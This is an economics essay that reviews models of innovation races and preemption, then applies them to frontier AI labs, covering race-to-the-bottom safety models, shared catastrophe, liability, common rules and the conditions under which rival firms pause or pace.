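Some of the racing firms have an older business to protect, and economists have disagreed about whether that makes them more or less eager to innovate. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow concluded that existing monopoly profit is a strong disincentive. Suppose a monopoly is worth 60 to its owner and an invention would raise that to 100. The owner gains only 40 from inventing, because it gives up the 60 it already had. An inventor with no such profits could gain up to the full 100 by licensing the invention to a competitive industry. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist can have the stronger incentive when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making an old one.

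In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped Arrow's assumption that only the monopolist could invent in its own market. In their model, which Vickers restates, an incumbent and an entrant bid for a patent that would let the entrant in. If the incumbent wins, it keeps a monopoly worth 100. If the entrant wins, competition lowers prices and each firm is worth only 30. The entrant will therefore pay up to 30 for the patent, while the incumbent will pay up to 70, the difference between 100 and 30. The incumbent bids more because it is protecting profits that competition would destroy, and it may buy the patent only to keep it from its rival.

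The two arguments compare the invention with different alternatives. Arrow's monopolist keeps its 60 if it does nothing, while Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent drops to 30 because somebody else will invent.

Preemption of this kind becomes expensive when there are many ways into a market. Vickers considered an incumbent that has to win every patent that could let a rival in, while the rival needs only one. In the example, the incumbent would pay for two patents at 30 each, but not for three. He also found that several incumbents may fail to keep an entrant out, because each would rather another paid. Reinganum added in 1983 that when success is uncertain and the winner would take the whole market, the incumbent invests less than the challenger, because it keeps earning its old profits until the discovery is made. Vickers thought that much of her disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery came from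 different assumptions about who moves first.

Alphabet is the obvious case in AI, because people can now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into Google. Arrow's argument for holding back does not apply to it, since rivals have already built good chatbots. Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies only in part. Alphabet has good reason to spend more than a newcomer with the same technology would, because it could lose search profits, and this fits Pichai's view that the downsides of falling behind are much worse. But there are many ways to build a competitive model, and no single purchase would keep every rival out. Alphabet can only hope to limit its losses in search, and that is worth less than keeping a monopoly.

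An incumbent can also try to keep rivals out by building capacity before they arrive. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that spare capacity deters entrants because its owner could quickly expand output and make entry unprofitable. Avinash Dixit replied in 1980 that this works only if the owner would want to use the capacity after a rival entered, rather than leave it idle to keep prices up.

Capacity is a believable commitment because its cost is already sunk. Suppose a unit of computing costs 6 to build and 2 to run. Before building, a firm will supply the unit only if it expects a price above 8, but once the unit is built, the firm will supply it at any price above 2. A rival that sees the finished data center should therefore expect low prices and may build less or stay out of the market. Whether firms in older industries built capacity for this reason is a separate, empirical question.

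If Alphabet could reuse surplus data centers, as Pichai says, building them is less risky but also does less to deter rivals. The easier it is to move capacity to other uses, the less that capacity commits Alphabet to a price war in AI, and the less reason a rival has to stay out.

### The value of waiting

When future demand is uncertain, waiting also lets a firm build if demand grows and save its money if demand collapses. Economists call this choice a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. Because building now gives up that option, a firm without rivals should wait until the project is worth much more than it costs.

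How far a market's value must exceed the building cost before a firm builds depends on how uncertain the market is. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) sets out the standard model. With a fixed building cost, a discount rate of 10% and profits that have no upward trend but fluctuate by about 30% a year, a firm without rivals should build only when a market at its current size would be worth 1.93 times the cost. If there is a rival, and each firm earns 40% as much when both have built as one would earn alone, the first firm builds when the market, served by one firm, is worth just 1.22 times the cost, so competition removes three quarters of the safety margin above cost.

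Greater uncertainty makes a firm without competitors wait longer to build, with no upper limit on the delay. Mason and Weeds proved that the delay does have an upper limit for a leader who fears preemption, and that with some parameters more uncertainty makes the leader build sooner. Uncertainty about how big AI will be is therefore a good reason for a lone firm to wait, but a much weaker one for a firm in a race.

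Fear of a race can also delay investment. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that can each start a research project aimed at the same patent, whose value changes over time. Starting first gives a firm a period as the only one doing the research, but it may also prompt the rival to start sooner, because the rival's option to wait is worth less once another firm could win the patent at any time. For some parameter values, both firms therefore hold back, and the first project starts later than it would if they cooperated. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody begins the sprint. AI developers are plainly already racing, so this result is more useful for explaining why a race might start late than for predicting that the current one will pause.

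### How well AI fits

Computing gets cheaper, chips age quickly, and rivals catch up within months. These facts affect the case for building early, but they do not all weaken it equally.

When computing costs fall faster, a firm gains more from waiting, but only if it can wait without losing the market to a rival. If the cost in the winner-take-all example fell by 40% a year instead of 20%, a lone firm would build after 5.8 years and earn 45 instead of 27. Racing firms would build after 1.7 years and still earn nothing. Falling prices therefore strengthen the case that the industry is building too early for its own good, but they give an individual firm no reason to wait if a rival would take everything in the meantime.

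Ageing equipment makes building early somewhat less attractive to a firm. If the winner must replace its equipment every five years at the price then current to keep its position, its lifetime cost rises by 29% and the date at which a racing firm builds moves from 3.5 years to 4.7. Its first machines would still wear out around the time a firm without rivals would buy its own. Ageing also makes capacity a weaker commitment, since a rival can wait for the chips to become obsolete. Buildings, land and power connections last much longer, so where they are scarce, the case for securing them early is stronger than the case for buying chips early.

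Fast catching up weakens the incentive to race the most. In the earlier market, where a firm earns 10 a year alone and 4 a year with a rival, if the second firm always builds six months after the first, going first brings only about 5 more in profit than going second. Going second saves about 14% of the cost, counting both the lower price and the interest. Going first is therefore more profitable only once the cost has fallen below 35, which takes 8.7 years. A firm without rivals would wait nine years, so the prospect of a short lead makes firms build only slightly earlier. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that whoever comes second in AI gets almost nothing, in a model where a disaster would hit both sides.

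That assumption would be right if an early lead grew by itself, for instance because the leader's AI sped up its research more than rivals could match. But if a lab that stops training loses its margins within months, as Patel claimed, each lead is brief and the lab must keep paying for new ones. Rivals who can always catch up also never drop out, so no developer can ease off as the leaders do in the models of Harris and Vickers. Quick imitation therefore weakens the case for one huge early investment but keeps yearly spending high.

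The executives have a better argument for building now, which doesn't depend on preemption. In the examples, a firm that waits loses only its place in the race and some interest. But Alphabet already has customers it can't serve for lack of capacity. If a data center would earn back its cost from those customers before its chips become obsolete, waiting for cheaper chips can lose Alphabet more in revenue than it saves on chips, whatever rivals do. This argument applies only to capacity for existing demand, not to capacity built years ahead of demand to be sure of arriving first.

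## Why models of an AI race predict too little safety

In the models so far, a firm that wants to move faster has to spend more money. An AI developer can also move faster by taking less care. It can cut short the tests it runs before releasing an AI model, or take chips away from safety research, the work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. The developer sees little downside to gaining speed this way, because other people would bear most of the damage if something went wrong.

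### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys the prize for everyone, however careful the losers were.

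A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A rival's safe win is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster when *e* is 1, and as good as its own safe win when *e* is 0.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all choose the same safety level *s*. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work. The gain and the loss balance when

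*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The table shows the risk of disaster when *μ* is 1, using the paper's formulas for three states of knowledge.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
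|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable one always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it chooses. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, since anything more would tempt the runner-up to overtake it by taking less care. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer, so the leader tends to choose less safety.

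More teams raise the risk, with one exception. If *μ* is 6, the enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If all the capabilities are public, the risk instead rises from 8% with two teams to 19% with five. AI developers are somewhere between these two cases, since published test scores show only roughly who is ahead.

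Enmity is easier to change than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every team pledges to give away part of the prize if it wins. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capabilities. If each pledges half the prize to causes that both dislike only 40% as much as a disaster, they behave as if their enmity were 0.625, and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. This works only if the teams trust whoever wins to pay, and it might be hard to sue a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

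The worst outcome in the original model is worth 0, so no team can expect to lose by taking part. This assumption leaves out the puzzle of why people who say AI might kill everyone are building it.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

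A simplified version of this trade-off shows how the results fit together. Suppose the firms have equal resources, and the industry would reach AGI at a hazard rate of 50% a year if it put everything into speed. A firm that puts a fifth of its resources into speed moves at a fifth of its top speed and, if it wins, has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 100, every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, and firms discount the future at 10% a year.

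| Number of firms | Disaster risk | Each firm's expected payoff | Disaster risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 30 | 8% |
| 2 | 23% | 8 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −7 | 28% |

With five firms, each expects to lose 7, and all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit alone would expect to lose 14, because the other four could still cause a disaster and the firm would have given up its chance of winning. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the policy school UChicago Harris, said in a summary from the school (2026) that firms still race "because other firms are racing".

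The last column shows why extra resources can lower or raise the risk. A firm has two motives for speed: it wants to beat its rivals and, if it expects to gain from AGI, it wants AGI to arrive sooner. When all the firms have more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the second motive weakens and they can give up some speed for safety. Above the critical number of firms, they expect to lose from AGI and want to postpone it, which gives them a reason to go slower. Extra resources weaken that reason, because slowing down no longer delays AGI by much. In the full model, too, extra resources lower the risk below the critical number and raise it above that number. A limit on computing power might therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two firms more dangerous.

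The effect of adding firms varies more between models than the effect of enmity does. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who all die if their activity passes a threshold that none of them knows. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. One likely reason is that each player then has a smaller chance of winning the prize but just as much to lose. So the claim that a race among five labs is more dangerous than one between two depends on fairly specific assumptions, such as a fixed pool of resources.

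### A disaster that hits leader and follower alike

It seems natural to expect that if the possible disaster is bad enough, everyone will slow down. Tan, in the preemption model mentioned earlier, first posted in December 2025, argues that this is wrong when the disaster hits everyone. The model has two players, which Tan describes as sovereign states, and either can deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V* to whoever deployed it. Otherwise each player loses *D*. If the follower gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

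leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player prefers to lead whenever *πV* is more than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 and costs 10 to deploy, the chance that it is safe is 80%, and each side loses 500 in a disaster. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each would rather lead, although both would do better if neither deployed. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises these expected losses to 130 and 200, but leading is still better by 70. Players deploy at an expected loss across a range of values that Tan calls the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

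The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy now if the player doesn't. The rival might also hold back, and if neither deploys, both get at least 0, which is better than losing 30. In the example, a player should therefore deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that its rival is about to deploy. That threshold rises to 65% if the loss from the disaster is 1,000, and to 93% if it is 5,000. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only to a player who is certain that its rival will deploy at once.

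Tan assumes this certainty. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the research organization RAND, restraint is stable if the harm risked outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have yet to start, whereas in a race already under way "the opponent's acceleration is the default". That may be a fair description of the present race, but the prediction of doom then depends on an assumption about how the rival behaves, not just on the disaster being shared.

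Tan has a better reply in the logic of preemption, since each side wants to deploy just before the other. This argument requires a player to be able to move immediately before its rival. Suppose instead that the rival needs six more months, in which safety research will cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. If a disaster means a loss of 500, the expected payoff from deploying now is still 45 higher than from waiting for the rival to deploy. If the loss is 5,000, waiting is better by 180. Tan accepts a version of this point, writing that if monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing the risks and wait.

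A player has more reason to race if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%. If a disaster means a loss of 500, leading the race lowers the player's expected loss by 50, and a worse disaster would make it hurry more. Both players can hold this belief about each other, though at least one of them must be wrong. A player who thought its rival was the safer one would have a reason to let it go first, but AI executives rarely say that their competitors are safer.

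In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), danger does deter firms. Two firms decide whether to deploy an AI product now or test it and wait. A firm that deploys first gains market share, but it is liable for part of any harm. It can withdraw the product if it proves unsafe. When the product is fairly likely to be safe, competition can make both firms deploy too early for their joint profit. When the danger is greater, too few may deploy, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience instead of taking the risk itself. When it is greater still, neither deploys, and competition makes no difference. The risk restrains these firms because only the firm that deploys an unsafe product pays for it. That assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot much better than a loss of control over AI, which could also harm the firm that waited.

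### Three labs in a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much competition speeds up the labs, which none of the models above does. It considers three labs in a hypothetical takeoff, the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on capability research, which makes its models stronger. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The earlier a lab finishes, the more likely it is to win the prize.

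Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is usually larger, so delay saves lives. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximize the labs' combined payoff. The benchmark is therefore what is best for the industry rather than for society as a whole.

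| Arrangement | Computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the harm it risks, but speed still wins the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

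The first row is an input. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative rather than as estimates. Gan also sets the 50% research share in advance, then works out how much a head start must improve a lab's odds for three labs to choose that share. A one-year lead would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The calculation therefore shows what could explain such a race and how far the labs would slow down if the incentives changed, but it can't show that labs race this hard.

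Two forces make the labs race. By finishing a month earlier, a lab gains 0.25% of the value it has at stake because the profits come sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. That makes 2.75% in all. The other force is what Gan calls the *hazard externality*. The danger a lab adds by speeding up threatens all three labs equally, but the lab counts only its own third of the loss. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay prevents three times as much danger as its own gain would justify, or 8.25%. Under the common rule, all the danger counts and the labs can't take the prize from each other, so 0.25% is enough. (These percentages refer to the hazard rate added up over the takeoff, which is close to a probability when it is small.)

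The share of the risk that each force explains depends on which one Gan removes first, because the forces multiply each other. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first, so that speed no longer affects the prize, eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. If the labs first start counting all the harm, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. Neither 91% nor 39% is the contest's true share; their average is 65%.

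The balance also depends on the assumed chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in catastrophe. If that chance is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, or 44% on average. The method breaks down if the assumed chance is below about 12%, because the labs would then put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, though those answers are not about a full-speed takeoff. The method also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

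In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows almost 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, even a research share of 0.06% would be larger than all the computing power the lab started with. The 69 months also depend on very patient labs, which discount the future at only 3% a year. At 10%, the rate in this section's earlier example, the common rule would lead to a takeoff of slightly less than 55 months and a risk slightly above 12%. Racing would still be far more dangerous than the common rule, but I would not read the exact length of the delay as a recommendation.

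In Gan's model, two racing labs would put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself add danger. If each new lab does add danger, each may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### Restraint, openness and more safety research

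One careful lab can't do much in this model. If it cuts its research share to 0.06% by itself, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the business each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the border, where rivals don't react to a small cut.

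Open source would reduce research to the level of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so no lab could win the prize by being faster. All the labs would also share one frontier, so extra research by one of them would change the common finishing date and the common danger in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh the two as the industry does.

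Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish their findings late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The calculation also assumes that the prize stays the same size, although a lab would probably earn less if its rivals had all its findings. And it includes only the danger from the labs' own models, not the danger from what other people might do with the published methods.

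Requiring more safety research would reduce the risk much less on its own than with a common rule on speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the labs would speed up and raise it to 66%. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

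These labs speed up partly because their payoff in the model leaves out customers' payments, so they have no reason to keep serving customers. A real lab that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money. A 25% safety share would therefore probably achieve more than the drop to 53.6% suggests, at least for labs that depend on revenue.

### When safety costs less than the models assume

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If careful work offset half of that loss by preventing delays or attracting customers, the effect in their formulas would be the same as doubling *μ*. With an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the risk would fall from 67% to 42% for two teams and from 83% to 67% for five. If careful work offset the whole loss, no team would have a reason to cut corners.

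A lab can also do more safety research without slowing its capability research. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), starts with a lab that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. If the lab takes the extra computing power for safety from the share that serves customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date, but the lab loses some revenue, which it may need.

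AI researchers call the loss of performance from making a model safer the "safety tax", and some safety methods keep it small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial texts to a model's training data to make the model more likely to behave well, which only marginally affects its general abilities. Developers are more likely to adopt methods like this. But safety work may still delay a release, since the slowest part may be testing the finished model while a rival releases its own.

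Customers will also pay for some kinds of safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition need not make AI less safe. A bank won't buy a model that invents account balances, so its supplier has a commercial reason to fix that. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. A customer who pays extra for a model that is less likely to escape human control gets only a tiny part of the benefit, and gets the same protection if somebody else pays. Competition should therefore produce plenty of the safety that buyers notice but too little protection against catastrophes.

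Labs will willingly do safety work that also speeds up development, but such work brings dangerous capabilities closer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers a fund for safety research, some of which leaks into capabilities, and calculates the level of leakage above which the fund does more harm than good. This threshold is higher if deployment is far off or if the research makes AI much safer relative to how much it speeds up development, and lower if a lot of safety work remains to be done. The proposed fund would therefore pay only for projects with measured leakage below a limit.

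Liability changes the result more directly, because it makes the firm that causes the harm pay more than the firm that waited. In the example from Tan's model, leading beat following by 70. The leader would have a 20% chance of paying any extra liability, so setting it at 350 would cancel that advantage. Because nobody could collect the money after the worst disasters, Tan suggests that developers post it before they deploy and forfeit it if they go ahead without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as society would want, the sum would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster. No company could post that much for a disaster that ended the world, so liability is better suited to disasters that people survive.

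Liability can also be set too high. Choi and colleagues show that a firm without rivals chooses the right time to deploy if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would sometimes hold back a product worth releasing. With a rival, even the right share of liability isn't enough, because each firm still wants to be first.

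The labs in Gan's model also each choose one research share and keep it throughout the takeoff, so none of them can slow down on condition that the others do too. This restriction matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can change speed at any moment, two evenly matched firms sometimes both pause.

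## When rational rivals slow down without being forced

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. A firm with this preference will slow down if it expects its rivals to follow, and race if it doesn't. In two 2026 papers, Fudenberg and Koh work out when such firms stop racing without a regulator. Both papers model two firms that compete for profit and can respond to each other's actions, where a disaster would end both firms' profits.

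### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm advances at the same speed until it chooses to stop. Stopping is permanent, and the rival sees it at once. The hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

Consider a firm that is level with its rival and expects the rival to go no further. Another month of progress would raise its profit in every later month, but it might also cost the firm all of that profit. The firm should stop once

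*π*′/*π* ≤ *λ*,

where *π*′/*π* is the rate at which its own progress raises its profit and *λ* is the hazard rate.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year while it is level with its rival. Half of that gain comes from better products and half from customers taken from the rival. The hazard rate starts at 5% a year and doubles every two years of progress, so it reaches 20% after four.

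Neither firm will go past that point. If one firm has already stopped, the other gains at most 20% a year by continuing and risks at least as much, so it stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so it knows that stopping at four years would end the race. Continuing isn't worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival stays where it is. The argument also works for more than two firms, as long as each can see when any other stops.

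The last firm still advancing has at least as much to gain from progress as a firm whose rival never advanced. In the example, a firm with such a rival would stop after about 3.5 years, when the hazard rate is 17%. This sets a lower limit, so in every equilibrium progress stops between 3.5 and 4 years.

This restraint is limited. If the two firms could agree on a common stopping date, they would ignore the customers they take from each other and stop after two years, when the hazard rate reached 10%. The chance of a disaster by then would be 13%, compared with 29% to 35% when each firm decides for itself.

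The result also depends on the danger ending when firms stop. If systems already built stay dangerous, stopping only keeps the hazard rate from rising further. In the main model, a constant hazard rate of 50% a year would stop the race at once, but it could not do so if the hazard continued after firms stopped. Fudenberg and Koh call the firms' attitude in such cases "nothing left to lose".

### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

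Confirming that a rival has stopped is harder than noticing a new product, because an idle research program looks much like a secret one. A firm that stops first loses customers to its rival while it waits for the rival to notice, and the danger keeps growing. If the wait is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Slow detection is a weak explanation for an endless race between firms that trust each other to be rational. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the interest rate is 10%. The hazard rate is a constant 100% a year, so a disaster takes one year to arrive on average. If each firm saw immediately when the other stopped, both would stop at the start. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if firms take more than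 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With a hazard rate of 60%, that threshold would be seven years.

Shorter delays cause a smaller problem, which is that each firm wants to stop second. If a firm needs a month on average to detect that its rival has stopped, stopping second instead of first is worth about 5% of the value of stopping together. But each firm loses about 6% from a month of racing side by side, so neither will wait long to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

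### Doubts about the rival

If each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop, whatever happens, that doubt weakens restraint more than delay does. A rational lab would behave the same way if its leaders were sure that AI is safe.

With the previous example's numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
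|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Both may stop at once, and they are less likely to race forever the more they trust each other |

If there is a 50% chance that a rival will follow when a firm stops, two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time. Even a small chance of this makes stopping attractive, because racing forever is worth only 12% as much as stopping together. This holds only when the danger is already extreme. If the hazard rate in this example were below 50% a year, a firm would gain more from progress than it risked, and would keep racing even if it trusted its rival completely.

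Faster detection can at first make matters worse. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But a firm that was supposed to stop on an agreed date can also keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped, and it loses less by waiting when detection is faster. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

Suppose each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational. If detection takes longer than about 28 months on average, a firm that waits for proof loses about half the value of a joint stop, which is enough to make both firms keep to the agreed date. Between 7 and 28 months, the loss from waiting is too small to sustain the agreement and stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, stopping first against a rational rival is worth more than 60% of the value of a joint stop, and restraint becomes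 possible again. An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one could therefore backfire between rivals who deeply distrust each other, though it would not between rivals with moderate trust.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A permanent stop is a lot to ask of a company. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety improves at a constant speed *g*, less than 1, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's technology is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up, which in this model means moving at speed *g*.

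A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit at a rate *α*, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β*. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both pace, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of each firm's profit, but it exposes the firm to the hazard rate *λ*. If *λ* is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, pacing is better for both firms when

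*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With *α* = 0.30, *β* = 0.20 and *g* = 0.5, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and by 5% with pacing. Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard rate is above 5% a year.

This does not yet make pacing an equilibrium. Suppose the hazard rate is 10%, the interest rate is 15%, and each firm picks a speed now and keeps it forever. The table shows the value of one firm's future profits as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

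| The firm's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10 | 3.3 |
| Race | 20 | 6.7 |

The firms again face a prisoner's dilemma, this time with a possible disaster added. Each firm earns 10 if both pace and only 6.7 if both race. But a firm that can choose only once earns twice as much by racing, whatever its rival does.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the rival can respond. If both firms pace only as long as the other does, and race forever after either breaks away, a firm that speeds up gets 6.7 instead of 20, which is less than the 10 it gets by continuing to pace. The threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

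The same threat explains why the firms can get stuck. A firm that slows down alone against a rival committed to racing falls behind without making anyone safer, since the rival's technology now sets the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, here 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
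- Above 15%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at every opportunity is not.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm that is slightly ahead. By slowing from full speed to *g*, it gives up 15% a year in growth but removes the danger until its rival catches up, because its own technology is the most advanced. If the hazard rate is above 15%, the firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows down in return.

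Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8, they would be 2% and 6%, because racing would bring little extra growth. Firms would also find it easier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else and not just their own lost profits.

Firms that wait too long to start pacing themselves may also find they no longer want to. If technology is already ahead of safety, pacing then requires them to pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. With the numbers in the table, both firms would do so only if technology was less than about 1.6 years of full-speed progress ahead. Beyond that, the wait would exceed 3.2 years, and both would rather race.

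It is hard to say which region AI is in, partly because an estimate of total risk does not give a yearly rate. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, well inside the racing region of this example. The same risk over an 18-month takeoff is 7% a year, a rate at which both outcomes are possible. People who agree on the total risk can therefore disagree about whether self-interest could restrain the labs.

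### Models that rivals cannot see

The threat to race in response works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. AI developers use new models internally before they release them, so a lab can pull ahead in secret. By the time its rival responds, the lab has a lead that the rival cannot close.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between finishing a model and releasing it. The rival sees only released models, and only released models bring profit or danger. In the middle region, firms can keep pacing if the lag is within a limit. For the numbers used above, the limit is as follows.

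| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

A lag of a few months doesn't undermine pacing unless pacing is already barely worthwhile. Firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard rate is above 15%, but no amount of openness can sustain it if the rate is below 5%. Racing remains possible at every lag.

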